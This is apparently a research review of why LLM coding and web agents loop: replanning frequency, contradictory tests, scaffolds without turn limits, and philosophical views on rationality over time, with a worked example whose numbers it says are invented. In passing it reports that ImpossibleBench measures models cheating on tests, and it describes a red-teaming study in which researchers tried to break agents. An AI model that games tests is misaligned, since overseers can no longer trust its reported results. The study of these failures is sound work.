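Planning at every step took more than three times as much text as planning every four steps, and most of the benefit disappeared.

The researchers also counted how often the agent in the network returned to where it had been two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned at intervals. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that replanning causes oscillation, but the count also includes some sensible moves, because an agent at a dead end has to turn back.

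Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, which fits the explanation quite well. An agent with no plan decides afresh at every step, and so does an agent that writes a new plan at every step. Neither has a plan that lasts long enough to guide several actions in a row.

Limited memory may also have contributed. The agent could see its latest plan when it wrote the next one, but the scaffold removed earlier plans and kept at most 16 observations. An agent can therefore return to a part of the network with no record of having visited it.

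Some models also didn't do best at a middle planning frequency. Llama-3.1-8B did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the network when it never planned, or planned roughly once at the start, than when it planned often. Constant planning hurt Gemini in Crafter partly because the model confused the markers around its plans with the ones it had learned for its own reasoning. This formatting problem would lower the score of even an agent that never changed its plan.

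### Training an agent to choose when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues first told the model to plan only when necessary, but it tended to plan either always or never. They then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 Crafter games in which the 70B model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. After that, the smaller model practised the game with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward.

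| Training of the 8B model | Score if it never plans | Score if it chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Example games only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Example games, then practice | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The fully trained 8B model slightly outscored the 70B model at the latter's best planning frequency, and wrote 85% less text. Without the example games, the model did worse when it was free to plan. As practice went on, the successful agent planned less often and kept each plan for longer. GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, rated 20% of the agent's plans as completed within 15 steps, up from 16% before practice, and another 41% as replaced for a good reason, up from 35%.

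These results show that the model learned to plan usefully, but not quite that it learned *when* to plan. None of the trained agents planned at a fixed interval, and one that planned every ten steps might have scored just as well. In a further test, the researchers penalized the agent for the text of its plans. It planned less, with little effect on its score, and they suggest that by then it had learned to do much of the planning without writing it out.

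### Two cases where constant replanning worked best

The clearest contrary result comes from Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*. Their agent writes a numbered plan for the whole task and revises it as it goes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this method and tested it on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a simple grid world, with three intervals between updates:

| Plan updated | Success | Average steps |
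|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

The agent that replanned most took the shortest routes, though it should have taken the longest if replanning made it oscillate. Lu and colleagues think frequent updates let it correct mistakes before they compound.

The comparison favours their own method, because they trained the model to update at every step. An agent trained to keep each plan for five steps might do better when updating every five steps. The success figure for every-step updating is also identical to the BabyAI score in their main results, which measures how direct the agent's route was as well as whether it finished. Still, a gap of 15 percentage points is large, and every-step updating also did better on step counts.

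The other result, from *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes from a simulated robot, with no language model involved. The robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A planner tries out many sequences of pushes on a learned model that predicts where the block will go, then picks the sequence with the best score. When the planner replanned at every step, it succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks across ten trained models. The average fell to 29.4 when it replanned every two steps, 16.8 every four steps and 12.9 every six steps.

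Replanning at every step also took four times as much search as replanning every four steps, so the researchers gave the four-step planner the same total computation. With more rounds of search for each plan, it succeeded on 34.2 tasks. Trying more candidate plans in each round instead helped much less, and it reached only 23.5. In this system, then, more rounds of search for each plan could replace replanning at every step. The researchers hadn't included this comparison in the study's written plan, and they never gave the extra rounds to the every-step planner, which might have improved too.

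Frequent replanning helped even when predictions were exact. With the simulator itself in place of the learned model, replanning every step succeeded on 60 tasks, compared with 42 for replanning every four steps. Correcting bad predictions therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason frequent replanning helps here. Each new plan also brought another search and looked a little further ahead.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four rules for choosing when to replan, such as waiting until the block strays from its predicted path. They compared each rule with a control that reused the rule's timings from a different task, so the replans came at typical points in a run but did not depend on what was happening in it. No rule clearly succeeded more often than its control. Some rules did better than random timing, but this advantage seems to have come mostly from replanning more often near the start.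 Paglieri and colleagues ran no control like this, though it would be a good way to test whether their agent chooses well when to replan.

### Replanning after a failure

People usually replan when something has failed, rather than at fixed intervals or constantly. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) studied replanning after failure on 104 tasks on live websites, mainly with GPT-5-nano. The agent wrote a list of subgoals and worked through them. If it repeatedly failed at one, it could replan once, either continuing from the last subgoal it had completed or starting over with a new list.

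Replanning substantially raised the shares of subgoals completed and tasks solved, but the new plans were less similar to plans based on human experts' annotations. When the agent wrote its plans in ordinary English, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart in its plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, and the share of its steps that matched nothing in the human plan rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. When it wrote them in a formal planning language, the share of human steps missing from its plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

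This second group of changes may not be a loss. The agent had learned something about the website before replanning, and a plan that suits what it found may well differ from the reference. The added, unmatched steps are more worrying, since they could be where the agent starts to drift. But the study included only one round of replanning, so it can't show whether the agent would later have abandoned the second plan and returned to the first.

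Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning. It was also the worst of the three models tested at carrying out individual steps, and a new plan doesn't help much if the agent can't follow it.

### What could reconcile these results

A small addition to the ten-step example produces all of these patterns. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent first picks an approach that can't work, and finds this out only when it next reviews its choice. Frequent reviews now save time as well as causing needless switches. The table gives the average number of steps to finish the job, using invented numbers:

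| Agent reviews its choice | No needless switches | Needless switch at 5% of reviews | At 20% of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10.5 | 13.9 | 42.1 |
| Every 2 steps | 11.0 | 12.4 | 19.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 12.5 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| Every 10 steps | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.3 |

An agent with perfect judgement should review its choice at every step. If its judgement is slightly noisy, reviewing every two steps is best, and if it is very noisy, every five. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the best interval changes with the amount of noise, even for the same job.

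Plan quality could explain part of the difference between Paglieri's results and Lu's. The Llama-3.3-70B agent that did worse when it planned constantly had not been trained to plan, whereas Lu and colleagues trained their agent specifically to write good plans and follow them. An agent with better plans makes fewer needless changes, which puts it nearer the left side of the table. In the pushing study, however, when the researchers made the block slide slightly more than in training, the learned model's predictions got worse and the advantage of replanning every step fell from 16.9 tasks to 8.2. With more sliding the advantage mostly vanished, although by then every schedule failed so often that there was little room for a difference.

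How an agent uses its old plan may matter more than whether it can see that plan. In *PilotRL*, the model gets the previous plan, keeps the steps already taken and revises the rest. The pushing planner scores what remains of its old plan in the same way as the other candidates, so the old plan can still be chosen. Paglieri's untrained agent could also see its old plan, but it had instructions to review the plan and then write one, which encourages starting over. Editing a plan makes the agent somewhat more likely to keep decisions that have no known problems.

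Detailed plans also go out of date faster than general ones. Lu's agent writes down a suggested action for each step, so after one wrong turn the next four instructions may be useless. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a general plan, such as "find food first", still works after small surprises that would ruin a detailed one.

The speed at which the environment changes, which was the deciding factor for Kinny and Georgeff, doesn't explain much here. Constant planning did worse in Crafter, where creatures move and attack, and best in BabyAI, where the grid mostly stays as it is until the agent acts. If speed were the main factor, these results should have been reversed. How much work a change of plan destroys may matter more. A block stays where the last push left it, so the robot can change its plan without losing progress, whereas a coding agent that switches approach may have to throw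 away a half-finished rewrite.

This view is somewhat speculative because the studies differ from one another in nearly every respect. Nobody has yet taken one coding agent, changed only how often it replans, and counted how many half-finished approaches it abandons.

### Which loops this could explain

Replanning without commitment fits best when an agent leaves a workable approach, gives a plausible reason, and later gives an equally plausible reason for returning. It does not explain well why an agent would send the same failing command three times, because deciding again at every step should, if anything, give the agent more chances to try something else.

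The agents' behaviour under a fixed plan supports this distinction. Giving phone agents explicit steps hardly changed how often their failed runs contained a loop, and planning ahead hardly reduced repetition in web agents. Aghzal and colleagues held the plan fixed to study how well agents carried it out. Those agents had no need to choose between approaches, but they still got stuck on individual actions. In 10.4% of failures they took the same action more than three times, and a third of all actions had no effect on the page.

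## The view that the task or the software causes the loop

Even a perfect agent could not submit a form on a web page whose submit button is broken. The explanations so far attribute looping to how the agent chooses or what it can remember, but the cause may instead be the task or the software. The task may have no solution, the agent may have no way to check its work, or the software may keep calling the model after the work is done. The log would then contain reversals and repeats even though the agent's choices were mostly sensible.

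### Tests that can't all pass

Suppose the date bug comes with two conflicting tests. One requires 03/04/2025 to mean 3 April, and the other requires it to mean 4 March. When the agent puts the day first, the second test fails, so it puts the month first, and then the first test fails. The agent makes each reversal in response to a real error message.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) builds tasks like this to measure how often models cheat on tests. One of its methods adds `assert f(2) == 5` next to an existing `assert f(2) == 4`, so no ordinary function can pass both.

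More often, requirements clash only because of how the agent tries to meet them. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied code that sets up cloud servers and storage. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote the code, a program checked it against security rules, and the model received the errors and had up to five rounds to repair them. In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, a check that had previously passed was failing after the next repair. Of the checks that failed this way, 36.6% passed again later in the same run.

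These figures probably overstate the problem. One rule can apply to several parts of the code, such as two storage buckets, and the 13.8% includes runs in which one bucket failed while the other still passed. Counting only unambiguous failures lowers the share to 3.3%. In 79% of the cases in the broader count, the model had restructured the setup while repairing it, so contradictory rules weren't the main cause, and a more careful repair might have satisfied both the old rule and the new one.

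New requests can also cause an agent to break its earlier work. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 11.4% of the requirements that agents had already met failed at a later check. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests and found 1,251 cases where an agent broke a test that protected existing behaviour. In 1,111 of them, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain. The agent had written that behaviour itself, but in a conversation it could no longer read, and it had never seen the tests. One agent concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", redesigned the decorators (wrappers around functions), and broke two tests from an earlier request.

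Contradictory tests justify only a few reversals. Once the agent with the date bug has tried both orders and seen each fail a test, trying the first again gives it no new information. If it can still read both results, it should report the conflict. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to detect such conflicts automatically. The method compares a task's tests with its description and supports its verdict with a machine-checked proof or by running a formal version of the description.

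### Going back as part of a search

Returning to an earlier state can also be a sensible way to search. Many search programs plan a whole route before they move, but *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1987) introduced a method for cases where "actions must actually be executed, as opposed to merely simulated", as they are when an agent edits real files.

A variant called LRTA* keeps an estimate of how far each place is from the goal. At each step, it adds the cost of moving to each neighbouring place to that place's estimate. It moves to the neighbour with the lowest total and records this total as the new estimate for the place it is leaving:

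h(s) ← min over s′ of [c(s, s′) + h(s′)]

Here s is the current place, s′ a neighbour, c the cost of the move and h the estimated distance to the goal.

Suppose a robot in a hall is looking for the exit. It can enter a storeroom or a corridor. The storeroom is a dead end, but the robot wrongly estimates that it is 0 moves from the exit. It correctly estimates that the corridor is 3 moves from the exit. Every move counts as 1.

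| Robot is in | Total via storeroom | Total via corridor | Total via hall | Moves to | New estimate for the place it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 4 | – | Storeroom | 1 |
| Storeroom | – | – | 2 | Hall | 2 |
| Hall | 3 | 4 | – | Storeroom | 3 |
| Storeroom | – | – | 4 | Hall | 4 |
| Hall | 5 | 4 | – | Corridor | 4 |

The robot enters the storeroom twice and finds the same dead end both times. The second visit is still useful because it raises the storeroom's estimate from 2 to 4, which finally sends the robot down the corridor. A loop detector might nevertheless count that visit as a repeat.

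In a second *Real-Time Heuristic Search* paper a year later, Korf proved that the method escapes every loop. Each move adds distance, so the program always gives the place it leaves a higher estimate than that of the place it enters. On any loop, the place with the lowest estimate is followed by one with an estimate at least as high, so the program has to raise the lowest estimate to move on. Every lap therefore raises the estimates, until a path off the loop looks better.

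The proof requires a finite number of places, finite estimates, a positive cost for every move, and a goal the program can reach from any of those places. An agent that can delete the only copy of a file doesn't meet the last condition.

Escaping can also take a long time. If the corridor were 103 moves from the exit, the robot would enter the storeroom 52 times before trying the corridor. *Search-Space Characterization for Real-time Heuristic Search* (2013) calls this back-and-forth, known as "scrubbing", a major barrier to using the method in commercial video games.

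Korf's original algorithm, RTA*, does better in this example because it records the second-lowest total, which estimates the length of the route if the robot comes back and goes the other way. The robot records 4 for the hall as it leaves, finds no second way out of the storeroom, and never enters the storeroom again. Korf changed the rule in LRTA* because the higher numbers can mislead a program that reuses them in later searches.

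A return visit is useful only if the agent revises its estimate of the approach it is leaving and uses the new estimate in its next choice. A language model has no table of estimates that updates by itself, so an agent that gives up on a date library should record how much worse the library now looks, as well as the fact that it was tried. For instance, it could note that the library can't read two-digit years and that a workaround would take ten steps. If nothing in the model's context makes the library look worse than before, the model may choose it again for the same reasons, and Korf's guarantee doesn't apply.

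### Editing without a test

An agent may write a correct patch and have no test that shows it. Whether it should keep editing depends on how likely the next edit is to help. Let q be the chance that the current patch is correct, α the chance that another edit repairs a wrong patch, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. Another edit improves the odds only if

(1 − q)α > qβ, or equivalently q < α/(α + β)

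Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates. They gave two small models C++ programs from coding contests and repeatedly told them to fix any bugs, without tests or a record of earlier rounds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small change at a time, always choosing its most likely output, it repaired 6.2% of wrong versions and broke 29.3% of correct ones. At those rates, another edit is worthwhile only if the program has less than a 17% chance of being correct. When the model started from wrong programs and rewrote the whole file each time, the rates were 10.1% and 7.3%, which raises the limit to 58%.

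Continuing to edit without a test can be reasonable, but often isn't. The models regularly reported bugs in correct programs, and many runs ended in a cycle in which the model added and removed the same changes indefinitely. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct program and a wrong one. Because the model received only the current code and always produced its most likely output, it repeated the same edits whenever it returned to an earlier version.

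The missing test explains only part of this behaviour, because how readily the model judges code to be buggy also affects how much it edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that tracks this judgement. When they suppressed the pattern, still without providing tests, the model stopped editing, so it preserved every correct program and repaired none of the wrong ones.

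Full coding agents also keep working after they have solved the task. *Termination Lag* (2026) tested five models and found that a median of 35–60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct patch. Agents used most of these steps to check and explore, which makes sense if they have no signal that the patch is correct, but later edits sometimes broke the fix.

Confirmation seems to help. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 that it had opened a file that the reference fix changes, its success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence, because the message confirmed where to edit, not whether an edit worked.

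### Software that keeps calling the model

Some loops continue because the scaffold has no rule that ends them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 Python agent projects for such gaps, using a tool that reads the code without running it. The tool translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls and limits, because agent frameworks often hide a loop behind a setting or a function call. It then looks for closed paths on which the program could keep calling a model or adding to its history, and checks whether a limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the whole path. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count as a limit.

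The tool found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those by hand, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). For example, when the model in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty answer, the software adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, no matter how many times this has already failed.

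Those 47 projects are under 1% of the total, although the tool missed some cases. The study shows only that these loops could run without end, not how often they do. A missing limit also doesn't start a loop, since in the NVIDIA case the model still has to keep returning empty answers.

Other software faults can cause the repetition itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change from March 2026 meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. To users, the model seemed to have got worse, and they complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed code review and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than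 a week to find the cause.

### Agents that keep each other busy

Two agents can keep a loop going even if each responds sensibly. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat access and lasting memory. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

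The agents were doing what they were told to do, and they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other along the way. A person had set up the exchange, so the agents did not start it themselves. When a researcher instead asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, Ash stopped after about three minutes.

In another test, Ash wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied whenever someone new addressed it. The software contributed to this apparent failure to keep to a decision, because it gave Ash no way to mute the channel or stop its own processing. Each new message called the model again, though Ash could still have written less.

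Agents can also undo each other's work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes 16 agents trying to build the Linux kernel with their compiler. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Fixes kept disappearing even though no agent had to reverse its own decision. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for the rest, so the agents could work on different bugs in different files.

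### What these causes leave unexplained

A fault in the task or the software can explain why an action fails without explaining why the agent repeats it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's `sudo` command failed because a program was missing, but that doesn't explain why the model sent the command again after deciding to drop `sudo`. Clicking a broken button a second time is a reasonable way to check whether the page is slow, but a tenth click is hard to justify when the first nine did nothing.

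Useful feedback was also often available, but in most of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent didn't react to it in time.

Missing confirmation also can't explain why an agent ruins a patch after a test has passed, unless the test was weak. Agents often write their own tests, which may cover only part of the bug. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at runs that an early-stopping rule would have cut short, and found that agents changed their patch after such a pass in 40% of them in the SWE-agent scaffold and 10% in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Stopping early would have lowered success by 2.8 percentage points in the first scaffold and 0.3 in the second, so on balance the later changes helped. It may therefore be reasonable for an agent to keep editing after its own test passes.

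It would be much harder to defend an agent that saw a thorough test pass, broke the patch with a later edit, and submitted it anyway. In Kim and colleagues' data, agents broke five correct patches, but the results don't show whether those agents had seen any test pass.

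## How to tell whether a loop is incoherence

An agent can waste forty steps in a loop even if every switch made sense given what the model could read at the time. Whether the agent behaved incoherently then depends on whether we count each model call or the whole run as the agent, since every call may have been reasonable even though the run went badly. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people.

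### One call or the whole run

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that only the decisions of a single moment can be rational or irrational. One example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by 60, when he inherits $100,000. At 20, he can sign a contract that gives $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes.

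The young man prefers to sign no matter what his older self does, and the older man prefers to give no matter what his younger self did. If both act on their preferences, the gifts cancel out and the money is gone, which both rank below giving nothing.

Hedden compares one person at two times to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. People don't usually call the pair of prisoners irrational, and Hedden thinks the same should go for the person. What you ought to do depends on what you can decide now, given what you now believe and want. You can decide to carry out a series of actions, but you can't make your later decisions in advance.

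Hedden's view fits a language-model agent even better than it fits a person. The call at step 40 can't decide what the call at step 41 will do. It can only add text to that call's context, so on Hedden's view it is at fault only if it chose badly given its own context.

Some loops are still mistakes on this view. If the nobleman could bind his older self and knew it, Hedden says, it would be irrational for him to sign the contract and leave the later gift open. Similarly, if the scaffold has a tool that locks in a plan, and the model knows about it and expects to waver, a call that doesn't use the tool makes a mistake.

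Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. The arrow doesn't move at any single instant, but it still moves. Likewise, you can disobey the order "Don't move!", but not at any single instant. Podgorski thinks some rules of rationality are like that order. They apply to processes such as reasoning, in which earlier mental states cause later ones. If lightning rearranged your beliefs, they would change, but not through reasoning.

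In this sense, two model calls belong to one process to the extent that the text from the first affects the second. A model that can read its reasoning from step 10 at step 40 may be continuing it, but the link is weaker if the scaffold has deleted that reasoning. On Podgorski's view, the same loop should count more heavily against an agent whose record is intact than against one whose record has been compressed.

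Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of Rational Powers in Action*, holds that someone can be rational at every moment of an afternoon and still irrational over the afternoon as a whole. Suppose you are baking a cake and stop to listen to the radio. One more moment of listening never ruins the cake, so it is always fine to listen a little longer, but if you keep listening, you never bake it. An agent that keeps checking a finished patch is in a similar position. The comparison fails if the agent knows it has a fixed number of steps, because running another check at the last step where it could submit is an ordinary mistake.

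The two sides may disagree less about an agent that reads its own notes. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, contrasts the rule "follow the plan you made yesterday" with the rule "follow the plan you now believe you made yesterday". The second refers only to the present, so even Hedden could accept it. A model can obey it by following the plan in its context unless it sees a reason not to. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality also requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans over time, though it also explores a version of that rule that applies at a single moment.

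Sequential incoherence, as defined here, applies to the whole run because it concerns the result of a series of choices. A run can be incoherent even if no single call was irrational. I think it makes sense to measure the loss over the run and look for its cause in the individual calls.

### Whether the agent wanted the loop

A loop is a loss only if the agent would have preferred to avoid it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour satisfies some set of preferences if preferences can range over whole histories. A creature twitching on the ground might want exactly that series of twitches. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not wasted the money, because they wanted the trip. By the same reasoning, an agent that makes an edit, reverts it and makes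 it again might have wanted that sequence.

Grace replies that the preferences that actually produce the behaviour are what matter. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars stand still, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve.

Grace also describes a bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The bot might have wanted this exact sequence. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has lost a dollar a week by its own standards.

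For a coding agent, the stated task makes it much less plausible that the agent loops because it prefers that pattern of edits. The user asked for a working date parser, and training rewarded the model for doing such tasks, so it probably prefers fixing the bug to following a particular pattern of edits. A limit on time or tokens makes this explanation less plausible still, because every lap uses up some of the limit.

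The strongest evidence would be the agent's own ranking of the results. A researcher could ask the model, in a fresh context, whether it is better to reach the same patch after 20 steps or after 40. The researcher should repeat the question with different wording and order, since both affect models' answers. An even better test would give the agent a real choice at the start of a run, such as whether to take a five-step detour that teaches it nothing. An agent that valued detours for their own sake should take it.

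Grace adds that these arguments may not apply to something that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. An agent that is only copying a command may be such a case, so it makes sense to check for copying before asking what the agent prefers.

### Noise, variance and stable cycles

An agent with one consistent ranking can still switch back and forth if its estimates are noisy, as in the ten-step example. But in a stable cycle, the agent makes the same switches again when it faces the same decisions.

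Resampling can distinguish random switches from systematic ones. A researcher saves the agent's context and files just before each switch, then has the model make that decision 50 times. If it switches from the regular expression to the library in 27 of the 50 samples, the original switch was close to a coin toss. If it makes that switch in 47 samples, and switches away from the library in 46 at the later decision, the pattern is systematic. With three or more approaches, the researcher can use the transitivity test to check whether noise around a single ranking could explain the choices.

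The error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measure is something else again. They split a model's error over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. For coding tasks, they record which of the project's tests each attempt passes and compare that with passing all of them. Here is how the measure would treat three invented agents on a bug with two tests, where the regular expression passes only the first and the library passes only the second:

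| What the agent does in each run | What it submits | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the fixes | Always the regular expression | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks one fix and never switches | Each fix in half of the runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternates until its steps run out | Each fix in half of the runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second agent never loops and gets the same score as the third, which always does.

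Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each coding task by length and found higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although both halves scored about equally well. This does not show that loops raise error-incoherence. Loops could cause the difference, but so could longer runs that explore more and end in different places, and the paper does not investigate the mechanism.

Averaging several answers also reduces variance but not bias, the stable part of the error. In a test of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, on science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent that gets stuck in the same loop every time would therefore gain nothing from averaging. Even for a noisy agent, averaging is often impractical because actions in the world are hard to undo and retry.

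The word "incoherence" caused much of the argument about the paper. A post titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent despite making hardly any errors, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, responded by revising the accompanying blog post to make clear that the measure is variance's share of the error, not the error's size. *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* favours a narrower label, "cross-sample error-consistency", which would have avoided some of the confusion.

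### Agents that notice a problem and carry on

Sometimes an agent's own text shows that the agent has the information it needs but acts against it. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies agents that state a conflict and then take an action that doesn't resolve it.

In one example, an agent had to recover lost database records from a log file. At steps 15, 25, 31 and 37 it wrote that the file was missing. At step 37 it also named a sensible alternative, working with the five records it had. But at step 38 it ran another integrity check on the same database.

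By their definition, an agent resolves a conflict only if it gathers information that could settle it, argues for one side, or changes its plan to suit both. An agent doesn't count as incoherent if it admits it is unsure and commits to the best available option, or if it moves on to a substantially different approach. Repeatedly trying variants of the same approach does count as incoherence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 complete runs by a Qwen3.5 model on Terminal-Bench 2 and marked any passages that fit the definition of incoherence. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 (94%) failed, compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). Three of the flagged runs had also served as examples in Claude's instructions, but 12 of the remaining 13 failed too.

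Simply counting words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" predicted failure about as well as the judge did. Runs with many of these words failed 90% of the time, compared with 39% for the rest. When each method picked 16 runs, the judge's picks included only one more failure than the word count's. Among 43 runs by a second model, Gemma4-31B, those the judge flagged failed 75% of the time and the others 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. Thirteen of the 43 runs contained no written reasoning, so the judge had nothing to flag in them.

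No person checked whether the flagged passages met the definition. The judge also read each run to its end, so visible signs of failure may have influenced what it flagged. Hard tasks could produce both more stated conflicts and more failures. In the failed Qwen runs, the first flag typically came 84% of the way through, when the agent may already have been in trouble for a long time.

The database example helps narrow down the cause. The agent had just written that the file was missing, so forgetting is a poor explanation for its next step. It may have copied the earlier database checks in its context, or its written reasoning may not have determined its action. This kind of failure matters on Hedden's view too, because a call that ignores a conflict in its own context makes a bad choice given that context.

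### Six tests

Each explanation predicts something different about what happens when a researcher changes one thing and lets the agent continue:

| Change | Incoherent preferences | Copied text | Forgetting | Replanning without commitment | Task or software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the missing record | Loop continues | Continues or gets worse | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Describe the past action without quoting it | Continues | Weakens | Continues | Continues | Continues |
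| Swap the order of the options | Choice changes if the ranking depends on context | Little change | Little change | Choice may change if the options are close | Little change |
| Hold the plan fixed | Switching stops | Exact repeats continue | Finished steps still repeat | Switching stops | Agent stays stuck |
| Raise the temperature | Switches become less regular | Exact repeats fall | Fixed loops break, some repeats remain | Switching may increase | Fault remains |
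| Remove a contradictory requirement | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops, if the contradiction was the cause |

These are tendencies, and each change can have side effects. Restoring a record also makes the context longer, so the researcher should compare it with adding an unrelated note of the same length. The researcher also has to reset the files to their saved state before every sample, or the agent will face a different problem.

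Incoherent preferences and replanning are the hardest causes to tell apart, because the loops they produce often respond to tests in the same way. One way to separate them is to hold the agent to one approach until it has nearly finished, then let it choose again. An agent that replans but counts the work it has already done should stick with that approach, because it has only a step or two left, while an agent with strong circular preferences should still switch.

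### A worked example

Suppose the agent with the date bug starts on the regular expression at step 10. At step 14 the tests fail on two-digit years, so it switches to the date library. At step 19 the library version fails on time zones, and it goes back to the regular expression. At step 24 the same test fails on two-digit years, and at step 25 it switches to the library again, having learned nothing new about the library since step 19.

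The scaffold summarised the history just before step 25. The summary quotes the code from both approaches and lists the faults of each, with the regular expression's faults last. It doesn't mention that the agent has already tried the library and left it. A researcher saves the state at that point and samples the decision 100 times under each condition. All the numbers are invented:

| Change to the context or settings | Switches to the library, out of 100 |
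|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Unrelated note added | 80 |
| Correct record of the earlier library attempt added | 76 |
| Library code described instead of quoted | 79 |
| Library's faults listed last | 29 |
| Higher temperature | 74 |

Giving the agent the correct record makes little difference, so forgetting isn't the main cause. Removing the quoted code hardly matters, so copying isn't the main cause either. The switch is too regular to be simple noise. The temperature result adds little evidence, because extra randomness tends to make any lopsided choice more even. But listing the same faults in a different order reverses the agent's usual choice.

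Next, the researcher has the software keep the agent on the library from step 25. The agent works around the time-zone problem and passes every test at step 33. The task therefore has a solution and no contradictory requirement to remove.

The order of the faults could have changed the agent's preferences or its beliefs. To find out which, the researcher asks the agent how many more steps each approach needs. When the regular expression's faults come last, the agent estimates 6 steps for the library and 11 for the regular expression. When the library's faults come last, it estimates 12 for the library and 7 for the regular expression. In both cases it picks the approach it expects to finish sooner. In a fresh context, it also consistently prefers to get the same patch in fewer steps.

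I would call this run sequentially incoherent, because the agent lost time by its own ranking and could have avoided the loss by staying with the library the first time. Its goal was stable, but it replanned without commitment, using estimates that depended on the order of the text. That is a weakness, but it isn't evidence of circular preferences. If the correct record had cut the switches from 82 to 5, I would have attributed the loop to forgetting.

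### How far researchers have run these tests

The record test has the best evidence, because Chen and colleagues deleted single records and other researchers restored lost facts. But these studies counted repeated calls, and an agent could respond differently when choosing between two approaches.

Gumaan ran the paraphrase test, but only on very small models. Pandya and colleagues also paraphrased agents' reasoning, but only after the runs had ended, and the judge still flagged all eight runs they tried. This tested the judge but couldn't show whether the agents would have acted differently.

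Duan and colleagues ran the temperature test on terminal agents. The evidence on fixed plans is less direct, because neither the phone study nor the web-agent study required an agent to stick to one of two workable approaches.

The experiments on option order tested single choices, not decisions made during a run. The contradictory tasks in *ImpossibleBench* would suit the last test, but someone would have to count reversals both with the contradiction and after removing it.

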